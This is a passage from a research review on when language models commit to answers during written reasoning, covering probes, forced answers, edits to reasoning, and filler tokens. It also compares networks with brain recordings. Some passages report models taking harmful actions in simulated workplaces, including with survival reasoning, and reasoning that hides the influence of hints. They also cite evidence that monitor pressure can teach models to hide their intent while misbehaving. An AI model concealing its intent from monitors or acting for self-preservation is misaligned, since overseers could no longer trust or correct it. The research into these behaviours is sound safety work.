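The probes could also be detecting features of the prompt rather than a decision the model has already made. In one of the two sets, many requests come with irrelevant tools. A probe that detects this mismatch will predict most of the model's decisions, even if the model has not yet decided anything. Comparing the probes with a simple classifier given only the words of the request would show how much of their success comes from the prompt.

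Steering also changed decisions here. At the greatest strength, it changed between 11% and 79% of them, depending on the model, the requests and which way the decision was pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it can't play songs. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. For one of the two sets of requests, two other language models judged how Qwen's reasoning had changed when steering made it call a tool. They usually agreed, and in 53 of the 58 cases where they did, they found that Qwen had invented facts, settings or wishes of the user to justify the call.

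Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but, like Cox's team, they kept adding it while the model wrote. They found that steering Qwen was more effective with reasoning switched on. On one set of requests, strong steering towards using a tool changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. The two figures should be similar if the model had fixed its decision at the start and the reasoning did not affect it. Either the reasoning carries part of the effect, or a longer text gives the steering more tokens to act on.

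*Why2Speak* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for another kind of action decision. It probed the activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning and at the end, and the decision became readable late. The paper also repeats the warning that a late probe may only be picking up what the model has just written.

A model's written reasoning can also be an incomplete record of what determined its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses probes to estimate whether a model's forecast is correct. When the researchers removed evidence that had a large influence on the forecast, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not reflect this in 23% of cases. Shifts in the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the probes' readings, compared with 0.22 with changes in the reasoning. The reasoning hid the influence of misleading evidence less often,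 in only 2.9% of cases. These results give little indication of when the model settled on its forecast, because an influence that the text omits could act at any point.

### Recall questions and harder ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison between easy and hard questions. They studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B, using four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

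The team used three methods to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning: an attention probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text so far and could reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and mostly rose together. The team calculated how much faster the monitor improved than the probe. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two kinds of question was smaller, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

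Part of the early gap arises because the probe must always pick an option, while the monitor may decline. That can't explain why the probe was so often right. On 215 of 522 recall questions, the DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

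Even on recall questions, later reasoning sometimes changed the answer. In one question, the model had to say what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

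Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations in the text were also more common when the model was less sure. They made up 4.5% of steps in the less confident traces and 2.0% in the consistently confident ones, and most were reconsiderations. But the team found no consistent order between these steps and shifts in the probe. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, written reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while for GPT-OSS they tended to come first.

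Which questions are easy also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the accuracy of probes on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A larger model has more facts in its weights and can often produce the answer without working it out in text.

Ordinary linear probes, which read a single token, did no better than chance at most points in these long texts, and only attention probes worked. This result also affects how to interpret the other studies. The early dip in the tool study, which used single-token probes, may mean that the decision was readable elsewhere in the text, not that the model had reopened it.

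### How often a forced answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. If A(0) is the answer with no reasoning and A(n) the one at the end, the last switch comes at

t* = the largest i for which A(i) ≠ A(i+1)

and t* = −1 if the answer never changes. They report that, for Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. This average hides enormous differences between tasks.

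| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort): answer never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool from a list | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Write a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

On mathematics, the answer changed at some point on about four fifths of the questions for Qwen and nine tenths for GPT-OSS. The headline figure seems to be based on smoothed answers. When tasks are weighted by their number of questions, Qwen's answer changed on about 37% of questions in the raw data and about 31% after smoothing.

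The smoothing counts a new answer only after it has lasted for k sentences in a row. This is reasonable for brief flips, since a forced answer can change briefly while the reasoning continues in the same direction, and multiple-choice traces contained one to two such flips on average. But it can also hide a real decision, because with k = 3, a model that reaches its answer in the last two sentences would count as never having changed it. This may be why smoothing raised the share of unchanged search queries from 74.7% to 97.3% for GPT-OSS.

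Even on harder tests, the answer often never changed. It stayed the same on 27.2% of questions from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, 35.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions, and 39.2% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. An answer can stay the same because the question is far too hard, as well as because it is easy. The model got only 5.2% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right, so many of its stable answers there must have been wrong, and some were probably guesses that the reasoning did nothing to improve.

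*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds more reversals before an answer settles. It tracks which of a fixed set of answers is ahead as the model writes. In 96 runs that ended correctly, the leading answer changed 4.26 times on average, and 6.61 times with a different prompt. The leading answer was usually stable by the time the model started to write its answer, even when that answer was wrong.

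The strictest test is in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). It dates commitment to the first point from which every later forced answer is correct:

k* = the smallest k such that A(j) is correct for every j ≥ k

On step-by-step calculations, answers forced right after the prompt, before any written reasoning, were often correct. Forced answers became less accurate partway through the reasoning and recovered later. Commitment to an answer mostly came near the end of the reasoning.

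That pattern is a problem for anyone who treats the first correct answer as the moment of decision, but it doesn't quite prove that the model lost an answer it had. Suppose a model can add two numbers directly, but the researcher interrupts when it has written out only half of the carrying. The half-finished text may bias the forced answer towards an intermediate result, even though the model would have finished the sum correctly without the interruption.

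### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the model's confidence as well as its answer. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the probability p(i) of the model's top choice. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

i* = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i−1)

They applied this to GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, GPT-OSS's confidence mostly stayed near its starting or final level. The largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often accounted for most of the change between the two levels.

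Before the boundary, the model's leading answer often differed from its final one. Traces with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without them. The model tended to go through the same guesses when it tried the same problem again, so they seem to be real candidates and not noise from the forced answer. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels. Changing numbers in the text also did much less damage after the boundary than before it.

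The position of the boundary varied mainly with the model. Gemma reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68%. These percentages depend on both how soon a model settles on an answer and how much it writes afterwards. For a model that finds the answer after 300 tokens, the boundary is at 15% if it then writes 1,700 tokens checking the answer, and at 50% if it writes only 300.

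Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the boundary more than difficulty does, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty. The two results may not conflict, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Models settle on an answer at the start for these questions, which are common on recall tests, so excluding them would remove much of the difference between easy and hard tests.

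The selection also limits what the boundary shows, because a clear jump is less surprising on problems where reasoning made a difference and ended in a confident answer than it would be in a random sample. On these problems, the model worked out its answer while writing, which is evidence against the view that reasoning only justifies an answer chosen in advance, even though much of the text came after the answer had settled.

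Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but they qualify this claim. They measured only the answer the model gives when forced to answer, so the later text could still help the model respond to follow-up questions or adjust its confidence. They also note that the forcing phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have continued deliberating.

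### An internal answer compared with the stated one

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the answer inside a model with the one in its text at every step, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. These two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

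The other 38.1% of steps were not necessarily written after a decision, because a mismatch can go in either direction. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own. If the correct option is C but the model is confident in B, the probability of C stays low, and every step counts as agreement as long as the text never states C. The team also analyzed right and wrong answers separately, which helps with this problem, but the overall average is hard to interpret.

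The scores varied much more between tests than between models, from 0.044 for one model on a planning test to above 0.9 on some recall and logic tests. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5 scored 0.193 with 14 billion parameters and 0.897 with 32 billion. A gap that large may have as much to do with how the lens reads the answer token as with when the answer is fixed. Training on written reasoning had no consistent effect. It barely changed the score at 7 billion parameters, raised it at 14 billion and lowered it at 32 billion.

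Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as confabulated steps, where the text continues but the internal probability barely changes. As further evidence, they report that the committed answer never changed during these steps in 314 examples. That is close to true by definition, since they selected the steps for their lack of change. However, the category does fit the stable stretches found in the other studies, which used forced answers to track the model's own answer.

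Li and colleagues also found that alignment tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found that the text and the internal answer progressed together on harder questions, but the two teams compared the internal answer with different things. Li's check detects the answer only once the text states it, which in a long derivation may happen only at the end, while Boppana's monitor could predict the answer from an unfinished argument.

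### What stopping early costs

If the rest of the reasoning changes nothing, a model should be able to stop early without losing accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough and took the probe's answer. With a threshold of 95% on the recall questions, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, a threshold of 80% saved 50% and also kept 97%. (The paper's summary instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, with similar accuracy, and doesn't state the thresholds.)

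Datta and colleagues used a linear probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should stop reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, stopping early saved 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while removing the reasoning altogether lowered it by 14.6 points. On mathematics, accuracy fell by 2.6 points when stopping early saved 41% of the tokens, by 20.5 points when it saved 58%, and by 60.3 points when all of the reasoning was removed. So most of the reasoning that could be removed with little loss of accuracy came after reasoning that the model needed.

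Stopping early can lower accuracy considerably even when it saves few tokens. Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on mathematics and used it to stop GPT-OSS-20B on logic puzzles. This saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. For some combinations of model and test, the probe signalled a final answer before the boundary on about a fifth of the traces. The savings of up to 55% reported in their summary come from Gemma and Qwen, while the most for GPT-OSS was 35%.

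These losses are net figures, like those for looped models that stop early. A two-point loss could mean that stopping early made two answers in a hundred wrong, or that it made seven wrong and preserved five correct answers that further reasoning would have changed to wrong ones. The loss therefore doesn't show that every answer was already fixed when the reasoning stopped.

Checking can be useful even when it leaves most answers unchanged. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 80 of 100 questions, and checking keeps those answers and corrects 12 of the other 20. The checking changed nothing on the 80, but skipping it there would have required knowing beforehand which 80 they were. A probe that predicts this well can save the tokens used for checking, but it must also identify the 12 questions that checking corrects.

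Checking also fails to catch some early mistakes. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an open model on a question about whether to walk or drive, where the right answer was to drive. Over 210 runs with different instructions, the model chose walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Letting it reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. It chose walking most often when the instructions required a fixed format with an early slot for the action. The model may have committed to an answer before it began to reason, as the title says. But a model that reasoned from scratch and overlooked the same point every time would produce the same counts, and results from a single question can't distinguish these two explanations.

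## Whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer

Probes and forced answers show how early an answer is available, but not whether the model uses the text it then writes. To test this, researchers change the text and let the model answer from the changed version. Models follow the text closely even on some questions they could have answered without writing anything.

### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

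Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the experiments that much of the later work builds on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued the reasoning from there.

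In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population that own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the written reasoning was changed to use 20% instead of 24%, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

| Test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
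|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are averages over all the places where the team cut the written reasoning or inserted a mistake. They show that reasoning can change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

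Today's reasoning models write far longer texts and often go back over their work, which makes the mistake test harder to interpret. If a model reaches the right answer despite an inserted mistake, it may have ignored the mistaken sentence, or it may have read and corrected it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents such corrections by damaging one step and deleting everything after it, then compares positions to find where damage affects the answer most. But the model must then answer from an unfinished text, which has all the problems of forced answers.

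### Removing a sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a text a model relies on. They took the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. The models always chose their most likely next token, so any difference came from the deletion, not chance. Another language model judged whether the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.

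The team then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which earlier sentence had changed the later one when deleted. Only one had. People picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even the most popular choice was right on only 40% of the 50 questions. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (38%) than on Qwen's (21%).

One question shows what kind of influence the study measured. While working out how far James runs in a week, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". That changes the order of the model's steps but need not change the answer, and both models solved all 15 problems. The study is therefore good evidence that people can't guess how one sentence leads to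 the next, but weak evidence that they misjudge what the answer depends on.

As with ablation, deleting a sentence can also understate its influence if the text gives the same information elsewhere.

### Finding the sentences that matter

Instead of deleting a sentence, researchers can have the model write a different one and see where it ends up. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten competition problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect text per problem, averaging 144 sentences each. At every sentence S, they let the model finish the text 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before S. From the second group, they kept the runs where the new sentence meant something different, and compared the answers:

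importance(S) = KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same. The importance of S is about 0.83 if 20% of runs without S and 80% of runs with S end in the right answer, and all the other runs give the same wrong answer.

By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. Forced answers made the calculations look more important. One problem, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the results differ. The model first multiplies five digits by four binary digits each to get 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal, and from then on most runs end in the correct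 answer, 19. A forced answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reflect this change, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. The calculation that follows changes the forced answer, but the model was already likely to write that calculation after sentence 13.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues improved the method in *Thought Branches* (2025). When they redrew a sentence, the model often expressed the same idea a few sentences later, so they kept redrawing until the idea no longer appeared. They tested four reasoning models in simulated workplace scenarios where the models sometimes took a harmful action. Sentences that gave the model's own survival as a reason disappeared after one to four redraws, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that stated plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

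Some of the difference found for plans could come from how the runs were selected. The method keeps only runs in which the idea never comes back, and a model that has decided against an action is unlikely to write a plan for it. The selection could therefore favor runs in which the model had already decided against the action. The weak effect of the survival sentences is more convincing, because this kind of selection would tend to make an effect look larger.

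Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of an inserted sentence depends on its source. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns that were handwritten, taken from other models, or generated by the model itself when resampled at that point. The handwritten sentences and those from other models had little effect on the decision, while the model's own had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the harmful action. An edit may therefore fail to change an answer because it doesn't fit the text, and studies that rely on handwritten edits may underestimate how much the written reasoning matters.

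### Suppressing a step without editing the text

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid both repairs and awkward edits by changing the model's weights. For each step, they train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step at that point, while keeping its other predictions close to the original's. Then they compare how confident the original and the copy are in the same answer:

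credit = |ℓ(a | h) − ℓ′(a | h)|

Here h is the question plus all the reasoning before the step, and a is the answer the original model gives when it has to stop there. ℓ and ℓ′ are the average log-probabilities per token that the original and the copy, respectively, assign to a.

Suppressing high-credit steps changed answers much more often than suppressing low-credit ones. The two groups of altered copies did about equally well on 25 unrelated problems, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. The team then used the credits to train two models to write less. Their texts became up to 62% shorter, and their average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose. The models evidently didn't need much of what they had been writing, although the training also rewarded correct answers and could have improved accuracy in other ways.

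The credit measures whether the computation behind a step contributes to an answer the model can already give before writing the step. It doesn't measure the effect of the written words, because the step's text is absent from both sides of the comparison. A step that helps only once it is written, because the model could not have worked it out in advance, might get a low score.

### A sum in which each line needs the one before

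Column addition shows how such a step works. Take 478 + 356. In each column, the model adds the two digits a and b and the carry c from the column to the right:

total = a + b + c
written digit = last digit of the total
next carry = 1 if the total is 10 or more, otherwise 0

A model that writes out its work might produce:

8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1
7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1
4 + 3 + 1 = 8, write 8

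The answer is 834. Someone could then change the end of the first line to "carry 0". A model that follows the text would get 7 + 5 + 0 = 12 in the second line, write 2, carry 1 and end with 824, but one that checks the carry against the 14 on the same line would still get 834.

Once the model writes the carry as a token, it can read it from the bottom layer in the next pass, so every column gets the full set of layers. If the model answers directly, it has to work out all the carries in one pass. That is easy for three columns, especially because a network can combine carries in parallel, but it gets harder as the numbers get longer.

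*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests whether a model uses the carries it writes down when adding. The researcher had Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, continue its written work on four-digit sums while blocking its attention to certain lines. Hiding the line that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random line, probably because the model could recover the carry from the line before. Hiding both lines lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. Other digits of the answer also changed, so losing the carry can't explain all of the errors. But the comparison shows how a model can depend on information in its text without depending on any single sentence.

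### Following a wrong text

The same paper replayed complete pieces of reasoning to two versions of Olmo 3. The earlier version was trained on worked examples, and the later one was also trained on preferences and on problems with checkable answers. On 100 sums of two or four digits, the earlier version got 99% right and the later one 98% when they answered directly. When the earlier version wrote out its reasoning, only 90 of its texts ended in the right answer.

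Both versions could solve the other ten sums directly. When the researcher gave them the wrong reasoning for those sums, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer on all ten. The later version repeated it on seven and gave the right answer on three. With only ten sums, the difference could be chance, but both versions usually repeated the wrong answer from the text even though they could solve the sums without it.

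This explains how a model can both commit to an answer early and depend on the text. On these ten sums, the model would have been correct if forced to answer before the first word, but its answer after the last word was wrong, so the early answer wasn't final. When the text leads to the answer the model would have given anyway, the output can't show whether the model relied on the text or on its early answer. Replaying a wrong text separates the two, much as swapping in another item's state separates the state from the input in a looped network. The replay shows that the text can determine the answer, but not that the model needs the text when the text and the early answer agree.

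The effect also depends on what researchers put in place of the text. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, and their models mostly kept their answers. Dots give the model nothing to follow, so it relies on what it can work out from the question. A wrong text offers another answer, and by the end it may contain most of the wrong digits, so the model may only have to copy them. The forced answers in the last section suggested that an unfinished text can be just as harmful as a wrong one. After two thirds of the reasoning, both versions of Olmo got only 17 to 22% of these sums right.

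Written reasoning can also carry the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they selected a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the text and let it finish 100 times. The more of the text they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and this rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. Across all the texts, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model less likely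 to reconsider.

### Extra passes without any content

Written reasoning could help because its content gives the model intermediate results to build on, or because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To separate these two explanations, researchers place filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer.

Filler dots give a model more positions at which to work in parallel, but they don't give it more steps in sequence, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed and so carry no result back to the bottom layer. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, a model could look up 74 at one dot and 6 at another, in the same layers, and add them at the end. In the column sum, the model would have more positions at which to work out the carries, but it would still have to finish them all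 within one pass.

Lanham and colleagues found no gain from dots in 2023. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training on problems whose steps can run in parallel. More recent large models benefit without such training. In earlier tests by Greenblatt, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in two large open models:

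| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

When the models added two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

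Filler helped most on the equations, which is surprising if it only helps with parallel work, since each step needs the result of the one before. But this chain is short enough to fit into one pass. Without filler, its intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with later steps in higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. The dots therefore probably make each step more reliable, but they wouldn't help with a chain that needs more layers than the model has.

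The model uses what it computes at the dots. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values at 100 dots from one equation problem into another. The first problem's answer then rose from about 236th to 15th in the ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed in 35% of trials but switched to the first problem's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes came from disrupting the calculation.

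Some of the benefit of filler may be unrelated to working on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler and 13 models, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. Which filler worked depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without any examples, the gain remained even after the researchers prevented the filler from attending to the question. The filler can't have held any part of that calculation, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. On the tasks that Brauer and colleagues used, however, filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if filler has to attend to the question to be useful.

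Baherwani and colleagues also note that filler can't match ordinary written reasoning. Extra passes account for part of the benefit a model gets from writing, but the content matters more on problems with many dependent steps.

### Reading the reasoning to oversee a model

These results bear on a common AI safety proposal, which is to have people or other models read a model's reasoning for signs of harmful intent. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity new and fragile. Baherwani and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that in simple settings, written reasoning may misrepresent what a model does, but complex problems often require the model to write its reasoning down. As the column sum shows, when a task needs more steps in sequence than one pass allows, some intermediate results have to go through the text, where a reader could see them.

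That makes written reasoning more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones, but not complete. The professor's hint changed the model's answers by influencing reasoning that never mentioned it, and the sentences about survival gave a reason that had little to do with the decision. A reader can't detect either problem from a single text, but comparing many can help. Macar and colleagues had a model assess the same CVs under different names, with hundreds of texts for each version. They found that the names changed which points the model raised, although texts of this kind almost never mention ethnicity or gender.

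A model can do useful work during meaningless filler text, and researchers can sometimes recover that work from its activations. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values 82 to 94% of the time, using only activations at the filler positions and a language model to interpret the results. The tasks were short and had clear intermediate values, so the method may do worse on a long, open-ended problem.

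Developers' choices also affect how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who found that strongly penalising a model for what a monitor saw in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intent while still misbehaving. With more computation between tokens, a model would also need to write down less, which is why OpenAI has stated limits on repeated layers in GPT-6 Astra.

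## What brain findings do and do not show about artificial networks

Researchers who study language models have borrowed ideas from neuroscience. They look for a workspace and for ignition inside a transformer, and they match a model's layers to moments in a brain recording. Each comparison depends on a correspondence between brains and networks, for example that deeper layers correspond to later moments. If that correspondence fails, even a well-established finding about brains is not evidence about networks.

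### Deeper layers and later moments

The best evidence for treating depth as time comes from people listening to a story. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. The patients heard a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and the team ran the same words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For every electrode, layer ℓ and delay t, they fitted a linear model

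signal(word, t) ≈ B·h(ℓ, word) + b

where h is the layer's vector for the word, reduced to 50 numbers. The delays ran from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after it. The team tested each fit on words it had not seen and noted the delay at which each layer predicted the signal best.

In the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, early layers fitted best near the start of the word and later layers afterwards. The correlation between a layer's number and its best delay was 0.85 there and above 0.9 in two areas of the temporal lobe. In one of these, the temporal pole, the best delay moved from about 100 ms before the word for layer 1 to about 400 ms after it for layer 48. An area close to the auditory cortex showed no clear order.

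The team tested whether the model's layers match the brain's timing only because early layers still represent the previous word, late layers represent the current one, and middle layers mix the two. They made 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by blending the vectors of the first and last layers. The real layers followed the brain's timing more closely than the blends did. Llama 2, a newer model, gave similar results to GPT-2 XL.

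The order of the peaks therefore seems real, but the correlation of 0.85 describes only that order. Two systems that both process a word's form before its role in the story could produce the same correlation with quite different computations. The fitted model is also a kind of probe, so it can't show that the brain uses the information, or when the listener settles on a meaning. Even if GPT-2 XL resolved an ambiguous word at layer 30, and layer 30 best fitted brain activity at 250 ms, the listener might have resolved the word at another time.

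The progression also took place within single brain areas, where successive layers of the model matched successive states of the same tissue. A recurrent network would produce this pattern. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that stacked recurrent networks might fit the cortex better than a transformer does, although they also consider that the circuits inside one area might be layered. The same ambiguity appears in vision research. In the challenge-image study described earlier, *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, Kar et al. (2019) improved the fit to late IT activity with either extra layers or recurrence, so a good fit to late brain activity doesn't show which of the two a network needs.

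### Predicting in both directions

Neuroscientists often call a vision network brain-like if its activations predict the responses of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also tested the opposite direction, using neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques to predict the activations of network units. The networks they tested explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but often had units whose activations the neurons could not predict.

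Suppose a network has 100 units, and 60 of them respond to features that IT neurons also respond to. Weighted sums of those 60 units could predict every neuron's response perfectly, but the neurons could predict only those 60 units, because the other 40 respond to something that IT doesn't encode. The usual test, which uses units to predict neurons, would still give this network a perfect score.

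According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the researchers used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. Electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons, so the missing information could be in neurons that nobody recorded. This is less likely because predictions from one monkey to another were equally good in both directions, even though the researchers had only a sample from each animal. It remains possible, though, because the electrodes might miss the same kinds of neuron in every monkey.

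*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a similar standard for models in general, that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Even if a model scored well in both directions, its mechanism might still differ from the brain's. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), researchers reduced the gap between the two directions by steering the geometry of a network's activations during training. This mostly improved predictions of the network from the brain, and the activations came to vary along fewer dimensions. A network with fewer independent features has fewer that brain activity could fail to predict, so its score could rise without its computation becoming more like the brain's.

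The fit is also worst for late activity during a task, which matters most for the question of later processing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares IT activity during passive viewing with IT activity during a task. Networks predicted the neurons less well during the task, and the drop was much larger at 170 to 200 ms than at 70 to 100 ms. Yet IT activity during the task was a better predictor than passive activity of which pictures the viewers would get right.

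A network that predicts IT well could still compute its label mainly with units that have no match in the brain. According to York University's release, the networks do rely on such components. Prediction alone can't establish this, since a unit may be unlike anything in the brain and also irrelevant to the label. Researchers could test this by ablating the unmatched units and checking, image by image, whether the label changes. Good prediction doesn't guarantee control of neurons either. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) discusses networks that predict neurons' responses accurately but differ widely in how well the images they generate can drive those neurons.

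### A workspace without a loop

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they assess Anthropic's claim that the J-space is a workspace and accept most of the comparison. The J-space holds what the model can report, it holds only a small share of what the model represents, and many parts of the model write to it and read from it. The same content can serve many tasks, while practised tasks such as continuing a Spanish passage run without it. In the theory, these properties separate conscious from unconscious processing in people.

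They were less sure about its capacity, because the estimate of about 25 active concepts seemed high compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. Anthropic analyzed those concepts further, found many near-duplicates, and estimated that there were one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

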